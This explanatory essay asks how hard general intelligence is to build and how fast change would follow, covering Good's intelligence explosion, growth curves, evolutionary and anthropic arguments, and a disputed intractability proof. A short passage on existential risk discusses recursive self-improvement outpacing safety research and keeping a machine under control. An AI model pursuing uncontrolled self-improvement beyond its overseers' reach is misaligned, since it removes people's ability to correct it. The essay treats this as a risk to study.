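# How Hard Is General Intelligence to Build, and How Fast Would the World Change After a Breakthrough?

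## What do the two claims say, and can both be true?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term in 2007 to distinguish such a machine from "narrow" systems that only play chess or only drive cars. According to IBM, he did so at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The machine would need general intelligence, which is the ability to learn and solve problems in nearly every domain where humans can, including unfamiliar ones. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field.

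Two common claims about AGI are that it would open an era of much faster change once built, and that building it is extremely difficult. Both can be true, because the first is about the years after AGI and the second is about the years before it. People often set the two claims against each other, but the man who gave the first its classic form held both.

### Good's argument and DeepMind's plan

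The British statistician Irving John Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Alan Turing had made a similar prediction in 1951, when he expected that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes Turing's remark in a timeline of early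 ideas about AI risk.

The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good's argument has an unstated step. The design process must repeat, with one AI building a second, the second a third, and so on, which is usually called recursive self-improvement. Repetition alone does not produce an explosion. If each machine improves on its predecessor by half as much as the predecessor improved on the machine before it (10 points, then 5, then 2.5), the process can go on forever and the total gain will never reach 20. So Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, and whether the gains shrink or grow depends on conditions that he did not work out.

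He also thought the machine would be hard to build. He wrote that its design was still at an early stage, that designers would have to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and that it would probably be very expensive. He roughly estimated that simulating all of a person's neurons would cost $100 billion, at $10 per artificial neuron. He doubted that backers would put up more than about £100 million.

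Good expected rapid change after the breakthrough because he guessed that going from ordinary human intellect to far beyond it would cost only as much again as reaching the human level. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that "at double the cost" the machine could be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation for the doubling. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. That counts against his judgment of the difficulty, but has no bearing on what would happen once the machine existed.

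Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Google DeepMind, turned the same order of events into a business plan. According to McDowell (2026), he pitched it to investors in 2010 as a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He meant building AGI and then applying it chiefly to the big questions of science and medicine. In 2026 he expected AGI around 2030, give or take a year. He also expected its effect to be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and to arrive ten times faster, over a decade instead of a century. He offers these figures to convey the scale of the change, and they don't come from a model.

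### The claim that it is hard

In his letter *Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng calls building AGI "one of the grandest challenges of our time". He sets the bar at any mental task that a typical human can learn, which is somewhat lower than matching capable humans. The roboticist Rodney Brooks goes much further, writing in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* that when surveys ask experts for the date of human-level AI, his answer is usually ten or twenty times as far off as that of the next most pessimistic person.

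The fullest statement of this outlook is *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient by a journalist and an AI researcher. They define transformative AI by its economic effect, as AI that would push growth well past anything in the historical record, and they use "hard" to cover two different arguments. The first is that AI systems at the time lacked abilities such as fine motor control, which concerns the difficulty of building general intelligence. The second is that regulation, institutions and habits would blunt AI's effect even if the technical work went well, which is an argument that change would be slow after a breakthrough. The two writers say they cannot rule out an intelligence explosion.

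Some critics reject the idea of general intelligence. *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, an article in Scientific American, quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik as saying, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." If intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, a single score for it means little. The definition above would still work, because it refers to the range of things a system can learn to do and doesn't assume that one inner quantity explains them all.

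### Five meanings of "hard"

People who call AGI hard may mean any of five things, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

AGI might be impossible in principle, meaning that no machine could have general intelligence however long people worked on it. A proof that humans do something no computation can do would support this claim. The human brain is the obvious evidence against it, at least for anyone who accepts that the brain is a physical system. Slow progress would not settle the question, because progress could also be slow if AGI were possible but far off.

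Or it might be computationally intractable, meaning that the machine could exist but finding it would take more steps than any real computer could perform. The board game Go has more possibilities than the universe has atoms, so no computer can check them all. But DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 because, as Hassabis explains in McDowell's transcript, a learned sense of promising moves can guide the search. A proof of intractability therefore matters for AGI only if it also rules out approximate solutions that engineers would accept.

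A third possibility is that AGI depends on a rare insight. The Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of superintelligence, suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight and that Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would not solve. Hassabis has named a candidate for what is missing, which is continual learning, an AI system's ability to go on learning as people do. It "has not been cracked yet", he told Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*. This view would gain support if known methods stopped improving at particular abilities however much hardware developers added, and if past advances turned out to have come from a few ideas that nobody could have scheduled. Anyone who holds this view has trouble giving a date for AGI, since the insight could come next year or in fifty years.

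AGI could instead require a great deal of compute and data. Compute means computing hardware and the operations it performs; engineers count total operations in FLOP (floating-point operations) and speed in FLOP per second. Good's ten-dollar neurons were an early estimate of this sort. A 2023 article in The Gradient cited warnings that another tenfold increase in compute would require hundreds of billions of dollars in extra hardware spending, and that high-quality text for training might run out by 2026. Claims like these include sums and dates, so readers can check them against company budgets and the performance of later systems.

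Finally, the path may consist of many slow steps, none of them mysterious. Brooks writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and a really hard step can take decades. The relevant evidence is how long each past advance took and whether the intervals are getting shorter. The people doing the research can easily misread it. DeepMind's first system for playing Atari video games went for months without winning a single point at Pong, and Hassabis wondered whether the company had started ten or twenty years too early. The system then won a point, and later whole games.

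### Before the goal and after it

How hard AGI is to build and how fast the world would change afterwards are separate questions, largely because the research workforce changes once AGI exists. People do most of the research leading up to AGI, but afterwards large numbers of machines could do it around the clock. A problem that took human researchers seventy years may or may not slow those machines down.

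The two answers can still be linked, in a way that depends on which meaning of "hard" is correct. If one insight is missing, data centres may already have the hardware to exploit it when somebody finds it, which would make rapid change afterwards more likely. If the obstacle is cost, each successor system may be expensive too. There is also no clear line between the periods before and after the breakthrough. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from AI that gives human researchers a little help to AI that does all the work, and such help could shorten the remaining path to AGI.

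The table places some recognisable positions. "Easy" here means within reach of present methods plus a few further advances.

| | Fast change afterwards | Slow change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to reach** | AGI is a few years away and will remake society within about a decade (Hassabis in 2026, in McDowell's transcript) | The engineering succeeds soon, but regulation, institutions and physical work hold back its effects (the social and economic argument in The Gradient, taken alone) |
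| **Hard to reach** | The first machine needs great expense or new insight, and then designs its own successors (Good; the Singularity Institute) | Many abilities are missing, and each one spreads gradually once it exists (The Gradient as a whole) |

Hassabis has changed rows. In 2010 he thought he might be starting work on AGI decades too early, and by 2026 he believed that most of the work was done. His expectations about AGI's effect on the world put him in the left-hand column both times.

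"Fast" also has two meanings here. Good meant that machines would improve quickly, while Hassabis means that society would change quickly. AI systems could improve rapidly for years while construction and hospitals changed little. A person who expects that belongs in the left column under Good's meaning and the right column under Hassabis's.

### Kinds of growth

Arguments about speed rely on the difference between linear, exponential and faster-than-exponential growth. In each period, linear growth adds the same amount, exponential growth multiplies the total by the same factor, and faster-than-exponential growth multiplies it by a factor that keeps rising. The numbers below are invented and could stand for any measure of what AI systems can do.

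| Year | Linear: add 1 each year | Exponential: double each year | Faster than exponential: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4 | Vertical asymptote: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | past every finite number |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | – |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | – |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | – |

All four columns show 2 after the first year, so someone with only the yearly figures could not yet tell them apart. This is one reason short records of progress support such different forecasts.

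The last column is an extreme case of faster-than-exponential growth. The first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into two years. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at the two-year mark but never crosses it. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Hassabis uses the word more loosely, for the era around the arrival of AGI.

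Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The formula would stop fitting at some point, just as an animal population stops growing exponentially when it runs short of room and the curve flattens into an S. Such a model can still be useful if it first fits over a large range of capabilities. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without an asymptote, as in the column that multiplies by 2, then 3, then 4. The standard equations of self-improvement leave out this case.

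Exponential growth can be slow. According to an article in The Gradient, trend growth in output per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded three per cent a year. At that rate, output per person takes about 23 years to double. "Much faster change" might mean a jump to a higher steady rate, such as doubling every two years. It might also mean a rate that keeps rising, which is a far stronger claim and needs stronger evidence.

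### Why the answer matters for risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, and some researchers believe that advanced AI poses one. People can study weaker systems and develop safeguards before AGI arrives, and they can notice and correct mistakes afterwards if the pace allows. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and to society's ability to respond, and that bigger jumps between models would leave no chance to learn from moderately powerful systems. If AGI is hard to reach and change is fast afterwards, nearly all of the preparation has to happen beforehand, possibly without anyone knowing how much time is left. People could try to gain time by deliberately slowing the work, but that has its own drawbacks. Good thought these were very serious, and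 his 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

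## Does the evolution of human intelligence show that it is easy to find?

Some writers think the origin of the human brain shows that general intelligence is fairly easy to find. Natural selection works without foresight, yet it produced people. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that engineers should therefore expect to produce intelligence "in short order". He compared them to the pioneers of aviation, who had birds, bats and insects to show them that flight was possible. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument two premises, that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

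Anyone who argues from human evolution that intelligence is easy to find must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined how much this objection weakens the argument. They found that the evolutionary record is evidence against many of the ways intelligence could be extremely hard to find, but not all of them.

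### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish an argument about how difficult the problem is from one about a particular method of solving it. Both arguments start from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence and the assumption that this was "non-hard", meaning that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck.

The argument from problem difficulty then adds two premises. The first is that if a blind process could find intelligence without great luck, building it should not be extremely difficult for engineers. The second is that if it isn't extremely difficult, engineers will probably succeed before too long, by one method or another.

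The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on genetic algorithms, programs that vary candidate solutions at random, keep the better ones and repeat. It adds the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to carry out, within a human timescale, as much selection as took place among our ancestors. Engineers could then produce human-level intelligence by repeating the evolutionary process, even if they never understood the result.

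In many cases, it seems reasonable to infer that engineers can do what evolution could do. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution and fairly easy for a modern civilisation. People have theories and can plan ahead, while mutation only makes small changes to what already exists. On the other hand, evolution had far more time and far larger populations to work with. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers needs its own evidence, and that enough such evidence would make the evolutionary argument unnecessary, because we could then expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution can't.

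### The cost of re-running evolution

Shulman and Bostrom roughly estimated the compute needed to re-run evolution. They left out everything before the first nervous systems, since engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. Testing the candidates usually takes most of the compute in a genetic algorithm, and here that might mean simulating each brain as it develops and learns. So they counted neurons instead of animals. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today. If each has 10⁵ neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵.

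Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To simulate a billion years in one year, a computer would have to run those 10²⁵ neurons at a billion times their natural speed. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second, and one with realistic electrical behaviour takes about 1.2 million. The most detailed models need roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each neuron, while models that treat groups of neurons as units might need as little as 1.

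Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, sustained for a year. The top of the range follows from their inputs (10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰), but the bottom seems to be an error, because 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 1 is 10³⁴. The table converts each figure into total FLOP and compares it with the training run for xAI's Grok 4 model. The research organisation Epoch AI lists that run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

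| Estimate | FLOP per second for one year | Total FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end as printed | 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁸ | 600 billion |
| Low end from the stated inputs | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 600 trillion |
| High end | 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 6 × 10²⁴ |

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so a larger run than Grok 4's may exist. But even a run with a hundred times Grok 4's compute would need about six billion times more to match the lowest total. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the lowest total in about 17 years and the highest in about 35. Much of the growth has come from bigger budgets, though, which cannot keep multiplying for decades.

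The computation needed could be much lower than the estimate. Natural selection doesn't select for intelligence alone. Large brains use energy and mature slowly, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before its ability to learn becomes useful. A lot of selection also went into contests between parasites and immune systems. Engineers could avoid this waste by selecting for intelligence directly, with tests that become gradually harder. Shulman and Bostrom say this might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures. Getting down to the amount used to train Grok 4 would take a reduction of between 12 and 25 orders of magnitude. The computation needed could also be higher than the estimate, which leaves out bodies and surroundings. If evolution on Earth was extremely lucky, engineers might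 have to repeat it on a vast number of simulated planets.

Developers have since built systems that hold conversations and write software without re-running evolution. So the enormous amount of computation needed to re-run it is a poor reason to think AGI can't be built. The much smaller amount used by present systems doesn't reliably show how hard AGI is to build either, because these systems learn from text that people wrote, which evolution didn't have to work from.

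### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Both versions still assume that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. Suppose a person gives even odds to two hypotheses. On the "easy" hypothesis, nearly every planet with life produces human-level intelligence, and on the "hard" hypothesis, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. The person then considers the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth.

Under Bayes's rule, we multiply the starting odds by how much more likely the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. If somebody had picked Earth at random from all the planets with life, intelligence here would be almost certain on the easy hypothesis and have a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ on the hard one. The odds would become 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the easy hypothesis.

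But nobody picked Earth at random. In a universe large enough for intelligence to appear somewhere, every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced it. This is true under both hypotheses, so the evidence multiplies the odds by one, leaving them even. The error comes from an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only observe from places that produced observers.

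Unlike intelligence, sonar isn't necessary for a planet to have observers. Shulman compares a theory that 1 per cent of planets have animals that use sonar with a theory that 90 per cent do. Finding sonar on Earth favours the second theory by 90 to 1, so someone who started at even odds would become about 99 per cent confident in it. It is therefore a mistake for an engineer to treat the evolution of sonar and the evolution of intelligence as equally informative about how easy each is to find.

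### Two rules that disagree

Whether the odds on intelligence should stay even depends on an unsettled problem in philosophy. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, such as all humans or all evolved intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), they should also treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

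Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Under SSA, a person who doesn't yet know their room number gives heads and tails even odds. If they then learn that they are in one of the first ten rooms, they favour heads by 100 to 1, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1 per cent of people would be after tails. Under SIA, the person starts out favouring tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that they are in one of the first ten rooms then makes the odds even.

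SSA with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings does not change the odds that intelligence evolves easily. SIA multiplies those odds by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because many more planets would have observers like us if intelligence evolved easily. Treating Earth as a random planet gave the same result as SIA.

SSA is disputed mainly because there is no agreed rule for choosing the reference class. In the coin example, if the class includes only people who already know they are in the first ten rooms, learning the room number does not change the probability that the coin landed heads.

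SIA has some intuitive appeal. Shulman imagines a radio show that flips a coin to decide whether to call one number from the directory or a hundred. A listener whose phone rings has good reason to think the show called a hundred. But SIA can overwhelm almost any evidence. Even if biologists had found evidence that made the hard hypothesis a trillion trillion times more probable than the easy one, a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard hypothesis is false. Under SIA, anyone who gives even the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must also become certain of it.

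Even SIA does not imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence always evolved quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth, and if it were common, aliens might have arrived here before humans evolved. SIA therefore tends to favour explanations of why we see no aliens that involve obstacles arising after intelligence evolves. For example, travel between stars may be impractical, or civilisations may nearly always destroy themselves first.

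Shulman and Bostrom did not choose between the two rules. Under SIA, the evolutionary argument is strong almost regardless of what biologists find, so the details of Earth's history matter mostly to people who accept SSA.

### Timing and the hard-steps model

Although observers had to appear at some point, they could have appeared much earlier. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for roughly another billion. Shulman points out that intelligence appearing in the first 1 per cent of Earth's habitable period would have been strong evidence that it evolves very easily. Instead, it took about four-fifths of that period.

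In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that evolution typically needs much longer than the lifetime of the Sun to produce intelligence, and that intelligence arose early on Earth by luck. He saw no reason why the typical time should be close to the Sun's lifetime, so it was probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If he is right, the path to intelligence must include at least one hard step, which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) defines as a step "against the odds within the allowed time".

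The economist Robin Hanson explained the mathematics with locks. In his example, people have one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Three of the locks would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. In one successful run, the three longest times were about 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours, so similar that you couldn't tell which lock was hardest. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would take about as long in a successful run.

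Suppose each hard step has a small, constant chance of happening per year. The chance that *n* of them happen in order within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *tⁿ* multiplied by all of those small chances. Among planets that succeed within their whole habitable period *T*, the share that have already succeeded by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)*ⁿ*. The small chances cancel out, so this share depends on the number of hard steps but not on how hard they are.

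With four-fifths of the period gone, the formula gives a successful planet an 80 per cent chance of producing intelligence this early if there is one hard step, 51 per cent if there are three and 21 per cent if there are seven. For twenty steps the chance is about 1 per cent, so Earth would have to be unusually early among successful planets. Shulman's estimate is zero to seven hard steps. Carter originally allowed only one or two, because he thought Earth had another five billion years. Timing can therefore rule out a long series of unlikely accidents, but not a single step with odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

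### Did life have to wait for oxygen?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) challenge the model's starting point in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, published in Science Advances in 2025. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. People usually consider each improbable because it seems to have happened only once.

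Mills and colleagues give two other reasons why something might appear to have happened only once. The first lineage to acquire an ability may take all the available space or change the environment so that no other lineage can follow it. Early photosynthesis, for example, filled the air with oxygen and destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Or the event may have happened several times, but the other lineages died out without a trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria around 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did something similar. Only three such species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had died out over half a billion years ago, biologists would probably still think that photosynthetic structures had been acquired from bacteria only once.

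They attribute the late arrival of humans to a lack of oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere became reliably rich enough only about 400 million years ago. Humans could not have lived here for the first 91 per cent of Earth's history, however easily intelligence evolves. Oxygen is an obvious reason for the delay, although Carter had written that it was hard to think of one.

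If Mills and colleagues are right, our late arrival no longer shows that intelligence is improbable. Much of the wait also becomes irrelevant to AI, because engineers don't have to wait for oxygen to build up in the atmosphere. However, their account doesn't show that intelligence is easy, and they say they have not falsified the hard-steps model. The selection effect still applies within the shorter period. If conditions suited humans from 400 million years ago and will do so for another billion years, we appeared about 29 per cent of the way through. Under Carter's formula, the chance of appearing this early or earlier is 29 per cent with one hard step in that period, 8 per cent with two and 2 per cent with three. Several hard steps in that period are therefore less plausible, but one is entirely possible.

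Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, accepts that any of the known steps might have been delayed until the environment was right. But he objects that the steps are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, with gaps roughly as long as the time that remains. The hard-steps model predicts this pattern, and he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps. He also argues that if intelligence is common, the empty universe needs some explanation.

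Hanson's point about spacing has some merit. Mills and colleagues themselves calculate an average gap of 0.84 billion years between the five candidates, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. But the pattern depends on which events go on the list, and researchers have proposed quite different lists. Astronomers may eventually get better evidence from other planets. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on older Earth-like planets if there are no hard steps, and rare if photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen was a hard step.

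### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Evidence from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently develop the same ability, also avoids much of the selection effect. Intelligence had to evolve in our ancestors for there to be human observers, but those observers could have existed even if crows had never become intelligent.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. The crow lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago, and an untrained crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have a sense of number.

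If getting from a worm's nervous system to this level of ability took extraordinary luck, we should not expect it to have happened so many times on one planet. Shulman and Bostrom therefore treat convergence as evidence that this part of evolution was not extremely difficult. This matters for AI because the insights engineers need are more likely to come from the evolution of brains than from the evolution of cells.

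They also warn that similar behaviour can come from different designs. A chess program beats people at chess, but its methods don't extend easily to other tasks, and the octopus brain might be a similar dead end. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to reach that level would usually be the only one there. Humans occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and may have driven other human species, such as the Neanderthals, to extinction.

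### Where a hard step could still be hiding

Luck may have played a role in the evolution of the early nervous system. Octopuses, crows and humans all inherited theirs from the same worm-like ancestors, so the fact that they evolved intelligence separately doesn't show that nervous systems are easy to evolve. Perhaps the ancestral design was unusually easy to extend. Most planets might quickly get a worse design, which would then fill every niche and prevent a better one from appearing. Shulman and Bostrom note that this kind of bad luck would reduce the number of planets where intelligence evolves without changing when it evolves on the others, so it would not be detectable with the hard-steps model.

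Such a step might be less of an obstacle for engineers than it was for evolution, because engineers can dissect the nervous systems of living animals and can abandon a bad design and start again. Computer models already predict the behaviour of single neurons well, although the models may be missing something important.

The other place a hard step could have fallen is between apes and humans. Our last common ancestor with chimpanzees lived six million years ago, which is recent in Earth's history. A hard step could still have fallen in so short a period, because if the emergence of human intelligence was the last hard step, observers would naturally find themselves soon after it. A second hard step in the same period would be unlikely. If there were five in all, the chance that one of the other four fell within those six million years is about half of one per cent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude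 that there was at most one hard step between apes and humans.

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that human intelligence consists of an "easy" module that natural selection can improve and a "hard" module that appeared by extreme luck in a chimpanzee-like ancestor. This fits the timing, but the post gives no independent evidence that the modules exist. A commenter objected that chimpanzees already solve problems and seem to be aware of themselves and of other minds, which would mean the hard module appeared earlier.

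Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, that the two great obstacles in the history of life were the genetic code and symbolic language, because in both cases a code and the machinery that reads it had to develop together. The genetic code is useless without molecules to translate it, and the instructions for making those molecules are written in the code. Unlike most animal signals, human language can refer to things that are absent or imaginary, and its grammar allows phrases within phrases. On this view, only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads past such an obstacle, and most lineages never find one. They present this as a conjecture, supported by a game-theory model and not by a measurement of how often lineages fail.

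Mills and colleagues see more continuity between humans and other animals. They cite a comparative review that found that every higher mental ability in humans has some precursor in other animals. These precursors don't show that human intelligence was easy for evolution to find, since a lineage could have all the parts for a very long time before a rare change made them work together.

If language was the hard step, engineers are in a better position than evolution was, because AI systems can learn from the enormous amount people have written instead of inventing a language of their own. These systems already use language fluently, so language is unlikely to be what still separates them from AGI. A hard step in some other part of human thought, one that leaves little trace in text, would be a more serious obstacle.

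## Has anyone proved that machines cannot learn general intelligence?

Nobody has proved this, although one group claims to have. Even if evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence, engineers might find an easier route. A mathematical obstacle would be more serious because it would apply to every method they could try. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues argued that there is such an obstacle to learning human-like behaviour from examples. Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto has since identified a gap in their proof. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue separately that mathematics cannot describe the human brain well enough for anyone to build its equal.

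### What makes a problem intractable

The satisfiability problem is to find a setting of a panel of switches that meets every condition on a list. One condition might be "switch 3 is on, or switch 7 is off, or switch 9 is on". With *n* switches there are 2*ⁿ* possible settings. A computer that checked a billion settings a second would get through all of them in 13 days for 50 switches, but would take about 40 trillion years for 100.

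A problem is tractable if some method solves every case of it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*³. It is intractable if no such method exists. With a method that takes *n*³ steps, the same computer would solve the problem for 100 switches in a thousandth of a second.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Satisfiability was the first problem proved to be NP-hard, in a result now called the Cook-Levin theorem. Researchers soon proved the same of many other problems that people already thought intractable. According to *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), this helped make NP-hardness a sufficient reason to regard a problem as intractable.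 NP-hardness does not prove that a problem is intractable, because nobody has shown that NP-hard problems lack fast methods. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

Researchers show that a new problem is hard by using a reduction. They take a problem they know is hard and find a quick way to turn any case of it into cases of the new problem, whose answers settle the original case. A fast method for the new problem would then solve the old one quickly too. The reduction works only if it produces genuine cases of the new problem.

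### The Ingenia Theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the argument for intractability in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows from a distribution D, which describes how people behave in different situations. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and the data contain no errors. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

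Van Rooij and colleagues call Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning. It is to find a program that behaves appropriately, and whose length is at most K, the amount of memory available. They set the bar for success very low. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of appropriate ones in situation *s*, then a random guess is right with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. The program *A* only has to beat this by a small margin ε(*n*), where *n* is the length of the description of a situation:

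Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If that power is 2, a margin of one in 10,000 is enough for situations 100 bits long. The method also doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as its chance of success meets the same kind of limit. The result holds even if the finished program would run quickly, so the difficulty is in finding the program.

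The reduction starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which the examples are strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. The problem guarantees that either some efficient program of length at most *k* predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling even these extreme cases apart is intractable in general.

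The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour, and set K equal to *k*.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat the whole procedure many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

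If a perfect program exists, the learning method should find a program that at least beats chance. If none exists, no program within the length limit can beat chance, and the tests will show this. The limit is necessary because a longer program might beat chance even in the second case. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is intractable and call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

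They conclude from it that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like one of its main capacities, such as language or perception. In their view, present systems are "decoys" that seem human only in easy tests and make errors in exponentially many situations. They also argue that building the capacities one at a time would not help, because combining them would amount to solving the same intractable problem.

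But they do not claim that thought is more than computation. The theorem assumes that a suitable program exists, and they describe human-like AI as possible in principle but infeasible in practice. Computable, a Dutch-language trade publication, quoted Van Rooij as going further and calling AGI with human-level cognition "impossible". Neerlandistiek (2024) reported one of her talks more carefully, describing the learning problem as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

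### The gap in the proof

Guerzhoy (2024) disputes the proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, which has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper. His main objection is that D means two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D describes human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples efficiently. A method might learn very well from human behaviour and fail on the artificial examples of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case step 2 applies it to a task it was never meant to handle.

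The appendix to the original paper requires the learning method to work "regardless of the distribution". The proof can be valid with that requirement, but it then shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, efficient program could produce. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known this in broad terms since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof does not depend on the data being about people, so "recognising the images in ImageNet" could replace "AGI" throughout. The proof would then show that learning to classify these images is intractable, although a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. In case ImageNet was a lucky exception, Guerzhoy adds a task that is certainly easy, learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.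 The same reasoning would also make that task intractable.

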